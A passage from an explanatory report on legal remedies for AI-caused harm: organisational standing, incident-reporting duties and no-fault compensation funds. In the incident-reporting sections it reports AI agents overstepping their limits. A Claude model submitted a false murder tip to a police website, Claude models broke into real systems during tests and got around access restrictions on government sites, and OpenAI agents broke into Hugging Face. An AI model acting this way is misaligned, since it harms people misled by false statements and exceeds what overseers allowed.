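An organization can also sue over its own injury. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), a fair-housing group sent Black and white testers to ask about apartments. The landlord's agents told a Black tester that nothing was available but told a white tester that there were vacancies. The Supreme Court let the group sue because the landlord's conduct had damaged its counseling service and drained its resources. For decades afterward, lower courts often let organizations sue if they had spent money responding to a defendant's conduct.

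The Supreme Court limited organizations' ability to sue on the basis of their own spending in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). Doctors and medical groups opposed to abortion had challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to make an abortion pill easier to get. The doctors didn't prescribe the pill, but the groups said they had spent money on studies and on informing the public about its risks. The Court unanimously held that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing." Otherwise, any group that objected to a policy could qualify to challenge it by paying for a report.

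The ruling soon affected a case about software, in which the Connecticut Fair Housing Center and Carmen Arroyo had sued CoreLogic. In *CFHC v CoreLogic Rental Prop* (2026), the Second Circuit quoted the Supreme Court and held that the center lacked standing. Arroyo could still sue as Mikhail's conservator, but her housing discrimination claim failed because the court found that CoreLogic had not caused the rejection.

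The Supreme Court had good reason to worry about groups that create their own injuries. But a rule based on spending treats a housing center that helps rejected tenants every day much the same as a group that paid for a study, even though their positions differ. The center can also compare many rejections, which a single tenant usually cannot do.

### Public-interest litigation in India

India's Supreme Court has gone much further than European legislators. In *S.P. Gupta v. Union of India* (1981), it held that any member of the public acting in good faith can ask a court to protect people who can't come to court because of poverty, disability or social disadvantage. The person asking need not have been injured or have those people's permission. The judges have treated letters as lawsuits, and have sent commissioners to collect facts when the people affected could not. They can also order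 the state to pay compensation, and in 1983 they awarded 35,000 rupees to Rudul Sah, whom the state of Bihar had kept in jail for 14 years after his acquittal.

The Indian approach has already been used in a dispute over welfare software. The state of Telangana used a system that linked government databases to decide who was too well off for subsidized food. Al Jazeera reported in 2024 that the system had wrongly excluded thousands of poor families. After an activist, S.Q. Masood, brought a public-interest case, India's Supreme Court ordered the state in 2022 to recheck about 1.9 million canceled ration cards. Families who had gone hungry did not each have to find a lawyer, but the order gave them no money for the food they had missed.

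This open access attracts people who want publicity or hope to hurt a rival. The court has responded by telling judges to check petitioners' credentials and impose costs for frivolous cases. India's courts are also badly overloaded, and orders in these cases often depend on the same officials who caused the problem to carry them out.

### Injuries that no organization has noticed

An organization can sometimes find harm that the people affected could not have noticed themselves. Global Witness bought job advertisements on Facebook to see who would be shown them. Facebook showed some jobs, such as receptionist, mostly to women, and others, such as mechanic, mostly to men. Women who weren't shown an advertisement had no way to know they had missed it. Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights group, took the results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which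 found in February 2025 that Meta had discriminated. The institute's rulings aren't binding, and it could not have identified which women would have become mechanics if they had seen the advertisements.

Testing works best when a system treats whole groups differently. Suppose a scoring program rejects 60 percent of older applicants and 50 percent of equally qualified younger ones. An organisation that submitted about 390 applications for each age group would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap.

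The man who lost a flat because a program confused him with a stranger is much harder to find. If the program makes that mistake once in 10,000 applications, an organisation would need to run about 30,000 tests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. He might benefit if another tenant noticed a similar mix-up and an organisation won an order for stricter matching, but he would still have lost the flat and wouldn't know to ask for compensation.

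Organisations also tend to learn about harm from people who complain. People who don't speak the language well, or who fear the agency that pays their benefits, are less likely to contact these organisations. An organisation may never notice a system used by one small town.

### Who checks the representatives

An organisation can claim to speak for millions of people who have never heard of it, might disagree with it, and may have little say once a case begins. When Greenpeace sued on behalf of the people of Bonaire, a Dutch Caribbean island, a court in The Hague held that individual residents could not join the case as parties (Chambers' *Collective Redress and Class Actions*, 2025).

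Dutch law therefore requires an organization to show that it is representative. The Privacy Collective, a foundation, sued the software companies Oracle and Salesforce over online profiles of about ten million Dutch internet users and sought at least €500 per user, according to Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity*. The foundation offered clicks on a "like" button on its website as evidence of support. In July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court held that anonymous clicks weren't enough. The foundation has to connect the clicks to individuals and show that a sufficiently large part of the group supports the case.

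This protects people from representatives they don't want, but it disadvantages people who don't know they were harmed. Someone who has never heard of Oracle's profile of her won't click a button to support a lawsuit about it. Requiring broad support makes more sense when an organisation seeks damages than when it only wants a practice to stop, because losing a damages case could end everyone's claims. Dutch law already relaxes some requirements for idealistic cases with little money at stake.

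The 2020 law has not so far led to the surge in lawsuits that some feared. Mondaq's *5 years of Dutch class actions under the WAMCA* reports that an official evaluation found organizations had filed fewer collective actions under that law than under the old one. The stricter entry rules may have kept out some good cases along with the bad ones.

Settlements create another conflict, because an organisation might accept a vague promise it can announce to its donors, or a grant for its own research, when the people it represents would rather have money. The EU directive requires a court to review any settlement over compensation, but member states can choose whether to let the court reject one simply because it is unfair. Both sides want the settlement approved, so the judge may not hear from anyone who would point out its flaws.

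Litigation funders can also push an organization toward a quick payout. The EU directive forbids them to steer a case against consumers' interests or to fund a case against their own competitor, and courts can require an organization to disclose its funding sources. Ireland prohibits such funding altogether, which avoids this conflict of interest but leaves organizations to find the money elsewhere.

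A case like SyRI would not interest a funder. After nearly two years of litigation, the court ordered the Dutch state to pay €3,250.51 toward the winning side's costs, including €1,900.50 for lawyers. Groups that bring such cases depend on donations and on lawyers who charge little, so they are likely to challenge systems that donors have heard of. The EU directive suggests public funding for qualified entities but doesn't require it.

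## Mandatory reporting of AI incidents

Mandatory incident reporting is a legal duty to tell an authority about a harmful event or a near miss, so that the information doesn't stay inside the company that runs the software. That company already has a record of every decision the software made, whereas an outside organization might need 30,000 tests to find the mistake that led to a man losing his flat.

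An incident report does not by itself give an injured person a remedy. The company must first detect the event, and the event must meet the law's definition of an incident. An official must then read the report, the injured person must learn of it, and she or someone else must act.

Suppose a scoring program wrongs 1,000 people. The company detects 600 of the cases, 300 of those meet the definition of a reportable incident, and officials read the reports on 240. Only 24 of the 240 people are told, and 12 of them make a claim. In this invented example, 1.2% of the people wronged make a claim. If the law required the company to tell all 240, about 120 would claim at the same rate. The 400 people whose cases the company never detected would still get no remedy, although they might benefit if officials made the company fix the program.

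### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. In the form, the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was making up example tasks and performing them on randomly selected webpages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms.

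The tip went to spam and never reached detectives. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

The police were called 81 days after the tip, and Anthropic did not know about it for the first 72 of those days. A law that allows 15 days from discovery, as California's does, would not have shortened the delay, and even a one-hour deadline would have saved only nine days.

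The tip doesn't seem to have hurt anyone. But suppose detectives had read it and questioned a man who lived nearby. He couldn't have known that software had invented the witness, and until October the police wouldn't have known either.

AI incidents are hard to detect even for a company that is looking for them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and reported three in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts. Staff didn't find a fourth break-in, which happened in January, until August, when they were gathering material for an outside evaluator. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. It discovered the false tip, a less serious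 event, 19 days after publishing that result.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the tip along with other cases, some involving government websites. In some of them, Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic notified each agency but did not name the organizations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but a member of the public who uses one of these sites can't tell from the report that it was involved.

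Anthropic probably had no legal duty to report the tip. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behavior that hasn't yet caused concrete harm. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but an error that makes one person lose her home will rarely matter to investors.

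### What counts as an incident

| Duty | What triggers it | Deadline | Who receives the report | Is it published? | Must the injured person be told? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order, since 2021 | Certain crashes with automated driving on | 5 days, or monthly for minor crashes | Federal road safety regulator | Mostly | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disrupted infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest harms | National authority or EU AI Office | Not required | No |
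| California's frontier-model law, since January 2026 | Physical injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, catastrophic harm, or dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency services office | Anonymized yearly summary | No |
| New York's frontier-model law, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | 72 hours | Office in the state's financial regulator | Yearly report | No |
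| State data-breach laws | Exposure of certain personal data | Varies; 30 days in California | Affected people and sometimes a regulator | Often | Yes |

California and New York wrote their laws for disasters involving the most powerful models. In California, a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. A developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or physical injury. OpenAI's agents didn't kill or injure anyone when they broke into Hugging Face, so that attack would probably have to be reported as dangerous deception of the developer, if at all. Neither law covers a lost job, a wrong benefits decision or a false tip, so New York's shorter deadline doesn't help people harmed in those ways.

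The EU's definition is much broader. It covers breaches of fundamental-rights law, which can include discrimination, so a hiring tool that marked down older applicants could cause a serious incident without physically hurting anyone. *Article 73*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the reporting duty. The authority that receives such a report must pass it to the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, and some of those can sue without a named victim. The developer must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation, which could preserve evidence that an injured person needs.

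A weakness of the EU reporting deadline is that it starts only when someone notices the incident. The developer must report once it has established a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. With a biased hiring tool, somebody has to compare thousands of applications to detect the bias. An employer that notices a problem tells the developer first. If the developer doesn't answer within 24 hours, the employer must report the incident instead, according to the law firm Freshfields.

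Article 73's published start date is August 2, 2026, but the duty to report applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for hiring tools and other stand-alone systems don't start until December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, Cuatrecasas gives a start date of August 2, 2028. Companies therefore probably don't have to file reports before those dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that stand-alone systems already on the market before their start date are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterward. An employer could buy a hiring tool in November 2027, leave it unchanged and never have to report anything.

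Under EU law, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must already report serious incidents separately and without undue delay. Many follow a code of practice on how to do so. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code is voluntary, though the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance.

### What crash reports reveal

The oldest of these AI reporting duties covers vehicles. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named manufacturers and operators to report a crash if the automated system was on at any point during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. They must report within five days if someone dies or goes to the hospital, if any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag deploys. For cars that drive themselves without supervision, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle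 is towed away, and companies report many less serious crashes monthly.

A company has "notice" of a crash as soon as it receives a complaint, a lawsuit or even a news story that alleges the relevant facts, whether or not it has checked them, so it can't easily claim that it didn't know. Late, incomplete or false reports can cost $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

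Reports of four crashes in poor visibility, including the one that killed Johna Story, led NHTSA to investigate Tesla's FSD. A lawyer for an injured cyclist can also search the published reports for similar crashes before spending anything on an expert.

But the reports can't show which cars are safest, because the order doesn't require companies to say how far their cars have driven. Suppose one company reports 50 crashes and another reports 10. If the first company's cars drove 50 million miles and the second's drove 2 million, the second's crashed five times as often per mile. Some companies, such as Waymo, publish their mileage.

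A carmaker that monitors its cars closely can look worse than one that doesn't. Many Teslas send crash data to the company automatically, while another manufacturer may learn of a crash only if the driver complains. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. Tesla has often withheld that account, which is usually what an injured person would most want to read.

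Some reports arrive late or omit important facts. Cruise's report left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported many crashes months after they happened. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

The latest amendment, in force since June 2025, gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The change seems reasonable, since reporting quickly doesn't help if nobody reads the report. The amendment also stopped requiring reports of some minor driverless-car crashes, and of crashes involving driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot that were reportable only because a vehicle was towed. Consumer Reports, a consumer group, objected to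 these exemptions and said the new version did little about under-reporting. Most of the 14 comments NHTSA received in 2026 supported extending the order, and the agency kept it unchanged.

### Telling the people affected

Unlike someone hit by a car, a tenant rejected because of a software error needs to be told that she was harmed. Data-breach law is the best-developed model for requiring that kind of notice. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information, such as Social Security numbers. A tenant-screening company therefore has to write to people if thieves steal files containing that information, but breach law doesn't require it to tell them if its software wrongly labels them bad tenants.

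Breach notices seem to reduce identity theft. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared states before and after they adopted disclosure laws, and estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by breaches by about 6 percent on average. The effect is modest, possibly because many people ignore the notices or can do little once thieves have their data. People whose exposed data hasn't been misused may also lack standing to claim damages in federal court, for the same reason as most of the class in the TransUnion case.

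A notice about a software error could be more useful, because the recipient can often act on it. Suppose a screening company finds that its program confused 2,000 applicants with other people. The company has their names and probably their addresses, so at $2 a letter it could write to all of them for $4,000. It could tell them which landlord received the false report and send a corrected one. Michigan's unemployment agency could have written to everyone MiDAS had accused as soon as it learned how often the system was wrong.

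Companies can notify the people affected only if they can identify them. Facebook, for example, could hardly identify each woman who might have become a mechanic if she had seen an advertisement. Notices would also lose their value if companies sent one for every trivial mistake, so a sensible rule might require them only for errors that could have changed a decision about someone's job, home, credit or benefits.

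### Whether companies have to obey the October demand

On October 9, 2026, the day Anthropic published its account of the false tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models," Eastland reports. The statement didn't define "incident," and the task force had not yet formally adopted its charter.

The demand probably has no legal force of its own. Officials can normally compel a company to report only if a statute allows it. NHTSA's crash order cites such a statute and the penalties for disobeying it, whereas the task force left its threat vague. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. The meeting began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology.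 Emil Michael, a defense official and one of the group's leaders, is to build a system through which labs would warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems.

The government could make parts of the demand binding. The FTC can order companies to answer questions about their business, and in September 2025 it used that power on seven companies that offer companion chatbots. An executive order by President Biden used a 1950 defense-production law to make developers report safety-test results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Lying to federal officials is a crime, so even a company that reports voluntarily has to tell the truth.

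Companies may comply anyway, since few want to anger a government that buys their products. In September 2026 OpenAI described six cases of unexpected or unauthorized model behavior and said it would publish such reports regularly, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). California alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only about a third of the incidents in which it lost control of agents. If the allegation is correct, voluntary reports omit many incidents.

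Even full compliance would mainly inform the White House, because the task force didn't mention telling the people harmed.

### Companies that would rather not look

Requiring a company to report the incidents it discovers may give it a reason to look less hard for them. Suppose each injury that a company finds and discloses costs it $200,000 in claims, and outsiders would uncover one in ten of the injuries it doesn't find. Not looking would cut the company's expected cost to $20,000 per injury. Looking would be worthwhile only if the penalty for injuries that outsiders find first exceeded $1.8 million, because a one-in-ten chance of paying both the penalty and the claims would then have an expected cost above $200,000. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, and its 15-day reporting period doesn't start until the company discovers the incident.

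This problem gets worse as reports become more useful to injured people, because a company that has to notify them will face more claims. Lawmakers can respond by requiring companies to look for incidents. The EU AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to monitor how those systems perform after sale, and the amending regulation gives the Commission until September 2027 to issue guidance on the monitoring plans. NHTSA's broad definition of notice also helps, because a company can't ignore a crash that someone else has described to it. Under either rule, a company might still not learn that its model had submitted a form to a police website.

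Companies also worry that claimants will use their reports against them in court. Some evidence on this comes from medicine, where the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study covered one hospital system and had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan. The patients also had a doctor to talk to, while a rejected tenant does not. Still, the results make it harder to assume that honesty leads to many more lawsuits.

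If fear of lawsuits does keep companies from reporting incidents, a law could bar claimants from using the report itself as evidence but still let them obtain the underlying records. A woman who learned from an inadmissible report that software had misjudged her would still be much better off than if she had never found out.

The last worry is that agencies will receive more reports than they can read. NHTSA expects about 9,574 a year from about 110 companies, or 26 a day. The burden on companies is small. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and costs roughly $250 in labor, for a total of about $2.4 million a year. But someone at the agency has to notice when a new report resembles earlier ones.

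Mandatory reporting can go badly wrong, as it did with medical devices. To reduce the number of individual reports it had to handle, the US Food and Drug Administration let some manufacturers file summaries in a database that the public couldn't see. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into it since 2016. The agency then ended the program and released the data. Publishing AI incident reports would let journalists, researchers and lawyers help read them, and if companies used a standard form, a computer could search the reports for patterns.

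### Confidential reports in aviation

In the fall of 1974 a United Airlines crew descended too early on the way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US aviation regulator responded with a system for reporting near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Crimes and accidents don't qualify, and airlines must separately report accidents to federal investigators.

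A similar system could help with AI near misses. An engineer who saw an agent escape a test environment could report it without risking her job, and other labs could check whether their own agents were doing the same thing. Her employer couldn't keep the incident quiet by deciding that it didn't meet a legal definition. A California law already protects some AI workers who report catastrophic dangers, but it is aimed more at disasters and violations of the law itself than at everyday errors.

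Aviation incident reports can omit identifying details because people usually know when they have been in a plane crash. Applicants affected by a faulty tenant score may not know about the error, so the company would need to keep a list of them. If it deleted their names to protect the engineer who reported the error, nobody could notify them.

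## Compensation funds that pay without a lawsuit

Someone who learns from a notice that software injured her still needs a way to be compensated. The woman who took four times the right dose because a pharmacy's AI misread her prescription lost $30,000, and no lawyer would take her case. A compensation fund could pay her without a lawyer. Under *no-fault compensation*, she would have to prove that she was injured and that the AI caused the injury, but not that the pharmacy or the developer was careless.

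Carelessness is often the most expensive thing to prove in a claim about software, so a fund that doesn't require this proof can save a lot of money. But an injured person still has to know about the injury, show that it fits the fund's definition and apply in time.

### The choices in designing a fund

A fund's designers have to decide which injuries it covers and how people prove cause. Covering only physical injuries makes costs easier to predict, but excludes someone who loses a flat because a program confused him with a stranger. If the fund presumes that AI caused any injury on a set list, it can decide claims quickly, but it will pay some people whose injuries had another cause. A fixed payment, like the Dutch government's €30,000 for parents, is quicker than assessing each person's losses but matches those losses less accurately.

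A compensation fund's money can come from taxpayers, from a whole industry, or from each company according to the harm it does. The fund can replace the right to sue or exist alongside it. It can also pay first and then recover the money from the wrongdoer, as the US oil spill fund does.

Existing schemes have made very different choices.

| Scheme | What the injured person has to prove | Who pays in | Can she still sue? | Share of decided claims that succeed |
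|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vaccine program | A listed injury within a set time, or that the vaccine caused it | Vaccine buyers, through a tax | Yes, after trying the program, with limits | 74% of those filed from 2006 to 2024 |
| US countermeasures program | That an emergency product directly caused a serious injury | Taxpayers | Almost never | About 2% |
| New Zealand's accident scheme | That an accident or medical treatment injured her | Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers | Not for compensation | More than 90% |
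| Britain's fund for uninsured and untraced drivers | That the driver was to blame | Motor insurers | Yes, if she can find the driver | Not comparable |
| Nuclear liability pools | That the accident caused her loss | Reactor operators, then sometimes governments | Claims go to the operator | Too few accidents to say |

### What 2,000 claims a year would cost

Suppose an AI fund expects 2,000 successful claims a year, averaging $50,000. It needs $100 million to pay the injured people, and $110 million in total if administration adds 10 percent. If ten companies of equal size split the total equally, each pays a flat levy of $11 million.

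Suppose one of the ten companies causes half the claims and could prevent 500 of them by spending $20 million. Each claim costs the fund $55,000, including administration, so the fund would save $27.5 million. Under the flat levy, the company would get only a tenth of that saving, $2.75 million, so it would lose money by fixing its product. Under a levy based on each company's record, it would get the full $27.5 million, which is $7.5 million more than it spent.

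A flat levy can also drive away the safest companies if joining is voluntary. Suppose five of ten companies each cost the fund $2 million and the other five each cost it $20 million. A flat levy would charge every company $11 million. The safer five would each save $9 million by leaving and paying their own $2 million in costs, and the levy for the rest would rise to $20 million.

Levies based on past claims work badly for small companies, whose records depend heavily on luck. A company that can expect two claims a year has about a 14 percent chance of having none and a 5 percent chance of having five or more. Insurers deal with this by mixing a company's own record with the industry average:

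*levy = Z × own claims cost + (1 − Z) × industry average*, where *Z = n/(n + k)*

Here *n* is the company's expected number of claims, and *k* sets how much evidence the insurer wants before it trusts the company's record. If *k* is 50, that record counts for 4 percent of the levy when the company expects two claims, and 91 percent when it expects 500.

A claims record also includes only the people who claim. If one injured person in ten applies, the company pays for a tenth of the harm, just as it would if one in ten sued. The company can lower its levy further by hiding injuries or disputing claims. A fund could instead base the levy on measured errors. If an audit found that a scoring program had wrongly rejected 1,000 applicants, the developer could owe a levy for all 1,000 even if only 30 applied for compensation. That would restore much of the deterrence, but the 970 who didn't apply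 would still get nothing.

Any of these funds could run short. If claims tripled to 6,000, this one would need $330 million. After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the international oil pollution fund at first paid people only 15 percent of their losses, because the claims far exceeded its limit.

### How the US vaccine program pays

Congress created the vaccine program in 1986 because it feared that lawsuits against manufacturers would cause shortages. The Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026) describes how the program works. An official table lists injuries known to follow each of 16 vaccines and how soon they appear. If a person's injury matches the table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause. For any other injury, the person needs a medical theory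 of how the vaccine could have caused it, a logical sequence of events and suitable timing.

Special masters, who are officers of a federal court, decide the claims. The program pays for medical care, lost earnings, and pain and suffering. It also pays a claimant's lawyer, even if the claim fails, as long as the claimant brought it in good faith and with a reasonable basis. The lawyer is paid separately and can't take a share of the award, so a $30,000 claim can be worth a lawyer's time.

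People who apply have a good chance of being paid. The program paid 11,050 of the 14,970 decided petitions filed from 2006 to 2024, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that runs it. *Report from the Department of Justice* (Pearlman, 2025) gives a rate of about 85 percent for the 17 months to November 2025. About 60 percent of compensation comes from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Settling lets the program pay people without resolving a difficult scientific question, though some of them were probably ill for other reasons.

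About half of petitions have succeeded since the program began, largely because thousands of families blamed vaccines for autism and lost. In 2011 and 2012, when the program was clearing those cases, it paid only 11 percent of the petitions it decided. So a fund's payment rate depends on who applies as well as how generous its rules are.

The vaccine program is slower and more expensive than "no-fault" might suggest, and the parties still argue over what caused the injury. A decision takes two to three years on average. Federal law allows only eight special masters, and they had more than 3,400 pending petitions in September 2025, or about 425 each. In fiscal year 2025 the program paid injured people $142.9 million and lawyers $63.8 million, about 45 cents for each dollar of compensation.

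Some payments have also lost value. HRSA (2025) lists a maximum of $250,000 for pain and suffering and a fixed $250,000 for a death. Congress set both amounts in 1986, and each would be roughly $750,000 today if adjusted for inflation.

The money comes from a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. A manufacturer that makes its vaccine safer still pays the same tax. This probably matters less for vaccines than it would for AI, because regulators test and license each vaccine before anyone can sell it.

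A person can reject the award and sue, or leave the program if she has no decision after 240 days. Few do, partly because the law generally bars lawsuits over unavoidable side effects.

The health secretary can change the table. The first Trump administration tried to remove shoulder injuries from it in January 2021, just before leaving office, and the Biden administration reversed the decision. If an AI fund relied on a similar list, politicians could try to remove harms from it too.

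### The program that refuses 98 percent of claims

Claims for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines go to a different program, which covers "countermeasures" that the government uses in a health emergency. By June 2026, people had filed 14,760 claims with it. According to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), the program had decided 8,004 of them, found 149 eligible and paid 90.

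| Reason for refusal | Claims | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Missing medical records | 3,081 | 39% |
| Missed the deadline | 2,673 | 34% |
| Not enough proof, or no covered injury | 1,682 | 21% |
| Product not covered or not specified | 419 | 5% |

Nearly three quarters of the people the program refused never got a decision on whether the product had hurt them. Applicants have only one year to file, and the program doesn't pay for a lawyer who could collect their records. Even among people who weren't refused over records, deadlines or the product involved, it found only 8 percent eligible. It requires "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused the injury, which is hard to produce for a new product. Showing that the injury began soon after a vaccination isn't enough by itself.

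The program was also unprepared for the pandemic. MedPage Today's *Vaccine Injury Claims Spiked During COVID* (2024) reported that the program had received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 because of the pandemic. It had four employees when the COVID-19 vaccine claims began arriving in 2021, according to KEVN's *Backlogged* (2024), a local television report. With a bigger staff, it has since sped up, deciding about 4,500 claims in the two years to June 2026, but it found fewer than 60 of those eligible.

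People whose claims succeed may get very little. The program pays only a death benefit and the medical costs and lost income that nobody else has covered. It pays nothing for pain. In data from HRSA (2025), one person with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, received $30.93. Someone whose claim fails can ask the agency to reconsider, but can't appeal to a court, and federal law bars almost all lawsuits against the manufacturer.

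The countermeasures program could reasonably have paid a smaller share of claims than the vaccine program, which paid 74 percent. Hundreds of millions of people took the COVID-19 vaccines, and some would have fallen ill soon afterward anyway. Lawyers also screen out some weak claims before they reach the vaccine program. But people with good claims can fail in the countermeasures program because they are too ill to gather records within a year. An AI fund could avoid that fairly cheaply by collecting the records itself and counting the deadline from when a person learns what caused her injury.

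Claims for AI harms could also arrive suddenly, since one software update can reach millions of people overnight. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that officials running injury schemes in three of four foreign countries had taken or planned steps based on their experience of the pandemic, such as signing contracts that let them hire staff quickly when claims surge.

### New Zealand pays for almost every accident

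In 1974 New Zealand replaced most personal injury lawsuits with a public scheme. It covers nearly every kind of accident, including injuries from medical treatment, and pays for care and 80 percent of lost earnings. In return, injured people can't sue for compensation, although they can still seek punitive damages for outrageous conduct.

The scheme handles about two million claims a year in a country of just over five million people, and accepts more than nine in ten. Most are for minor injuries such as sprains. Patients usually need to know little about the rules, because the doctor or physiotherapist who treats them files the claim. The agency normally has 21 days to decide a simple claim and up to nine months for a complicated one. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the patient as covered. In the American countermeasures program, by contrast, an injured person gets no compensation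 for as long as the agency delays.

This scheme could cover many injuries caused by AI without new rules. If a hospital's diagnostic software led a doctor to give a patient the wrong drug, the patient could claim for a treatment injury. She wouldn't have to know that the hospital used AI, as long as somebody recognized that the treatment had hurt her.

The developer might pay nothing. Employers in dangerous industries pay higher levies, and large employers' levies also depend on their own claims, but those levies mostly cover workplace injuries. The scheme pays for treatment injuries out of general taxes and a levy on workers' earnings, so neither the hospital nor a software company abroad pays more when the software hurts a patient. Most of the pressure to be careful therefore has to come from regulators and professional bodies.

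The scheme also leaves out financial losses and most mental harm without a physical injury. A man who lost his job because of a false fraud alert would need another legal claim.

### Injuries that a wrongdoer can't afford

Winning a lawsuit doesn't help if the defendant is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the damages. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that companies too poor to pay for the harm they do also take too little care. Suppose a start-up with $1 million runs an AI system that has a 2 percent chance each year of doing $10 million of harm. Halving the risk would cost $60,000 and prevent an average of $100,000 of harm a year. But the start-up can't lose more than its $1 million, so the precaution is worth only $10,000 to it.

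Suppose the law required a start-up to insure against the full $10 million of harm its AI system could cause. A precaution that cut the chance of that harm by one percentage point would lower the start-up's premium by about $100,000, if the insurer could verify the precaution. A fund paid for by other companies would compensate victims but give the start-up no added reason to be careful, so it makes sense to require insurance and use a fund only when the insurance fails.

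Many countries already have compensation funds for road accidents. Every EU country must have a body that pays people hurt by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. In Britain this is the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers set up in 1946 and fund through a levy. It has estimated that uninsured and unidentified drivers injure about 26,000 people a year. The Bureau pays when the driver can't pay or can't be found, but the injured person still has to show that the driver was to blame. It can then recover the money from an uninsured driver who is able to pay.

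A similar bureau could pay people injured by AI developers that have gone bankrupt, or by an AI agent whose owner nobody can identify. The bureau would need a way to tell whether an AI agent was involved, which is harder than telling whether a car hit someone.

Nuclear accidents raise the same problem on a larger scale, because one accident could bankrupt the reactor's operator. American reactor owners each buy about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion, so each has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. Under the Paris Convention, which covers much of Western Europe, the operator's insurance provides at least €700 million, the country where the reactor is located provides another €500 million, and the member governments together provide €300 million.

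Nuclear insurance pools can pay quickly when the cause of a loss is obvious. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, insurers began advancing living expenses to evacuated families within days. But about 2,000 residents who blamed the radiation for cancer and other illnesses lost in court because they couldn't prove the link.

The pools may also be too small. Payments to people affected by the 2011 Fukushima disaster have passed ¥10 trillion (more than $60 billion), and the operator needed the Japanese government's help to make them. The €1.5 billion available under the Paris Convention would have covered less than 3 percent of those payments.

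### Proposals for AI

A proposal published in 2024 would create an EU fund to compensate for deaths and injuries caused by AI systems that the AI Act classifies as "high-risk". It would cover both physical injury and recognized psychiatric harm. Claimants would not have to prove that the system was defective. One official would decide simple claims, and a panel of three would decide harder ones. Developers would pay a levy into the fund, or distributors would if the developer was outside the EU. People could still sue over property damage and financial losses, and the fund could perhaps recover its payments from a company at fault. The proposal leaves the size of the levy and the fund's effect on safety to later research.

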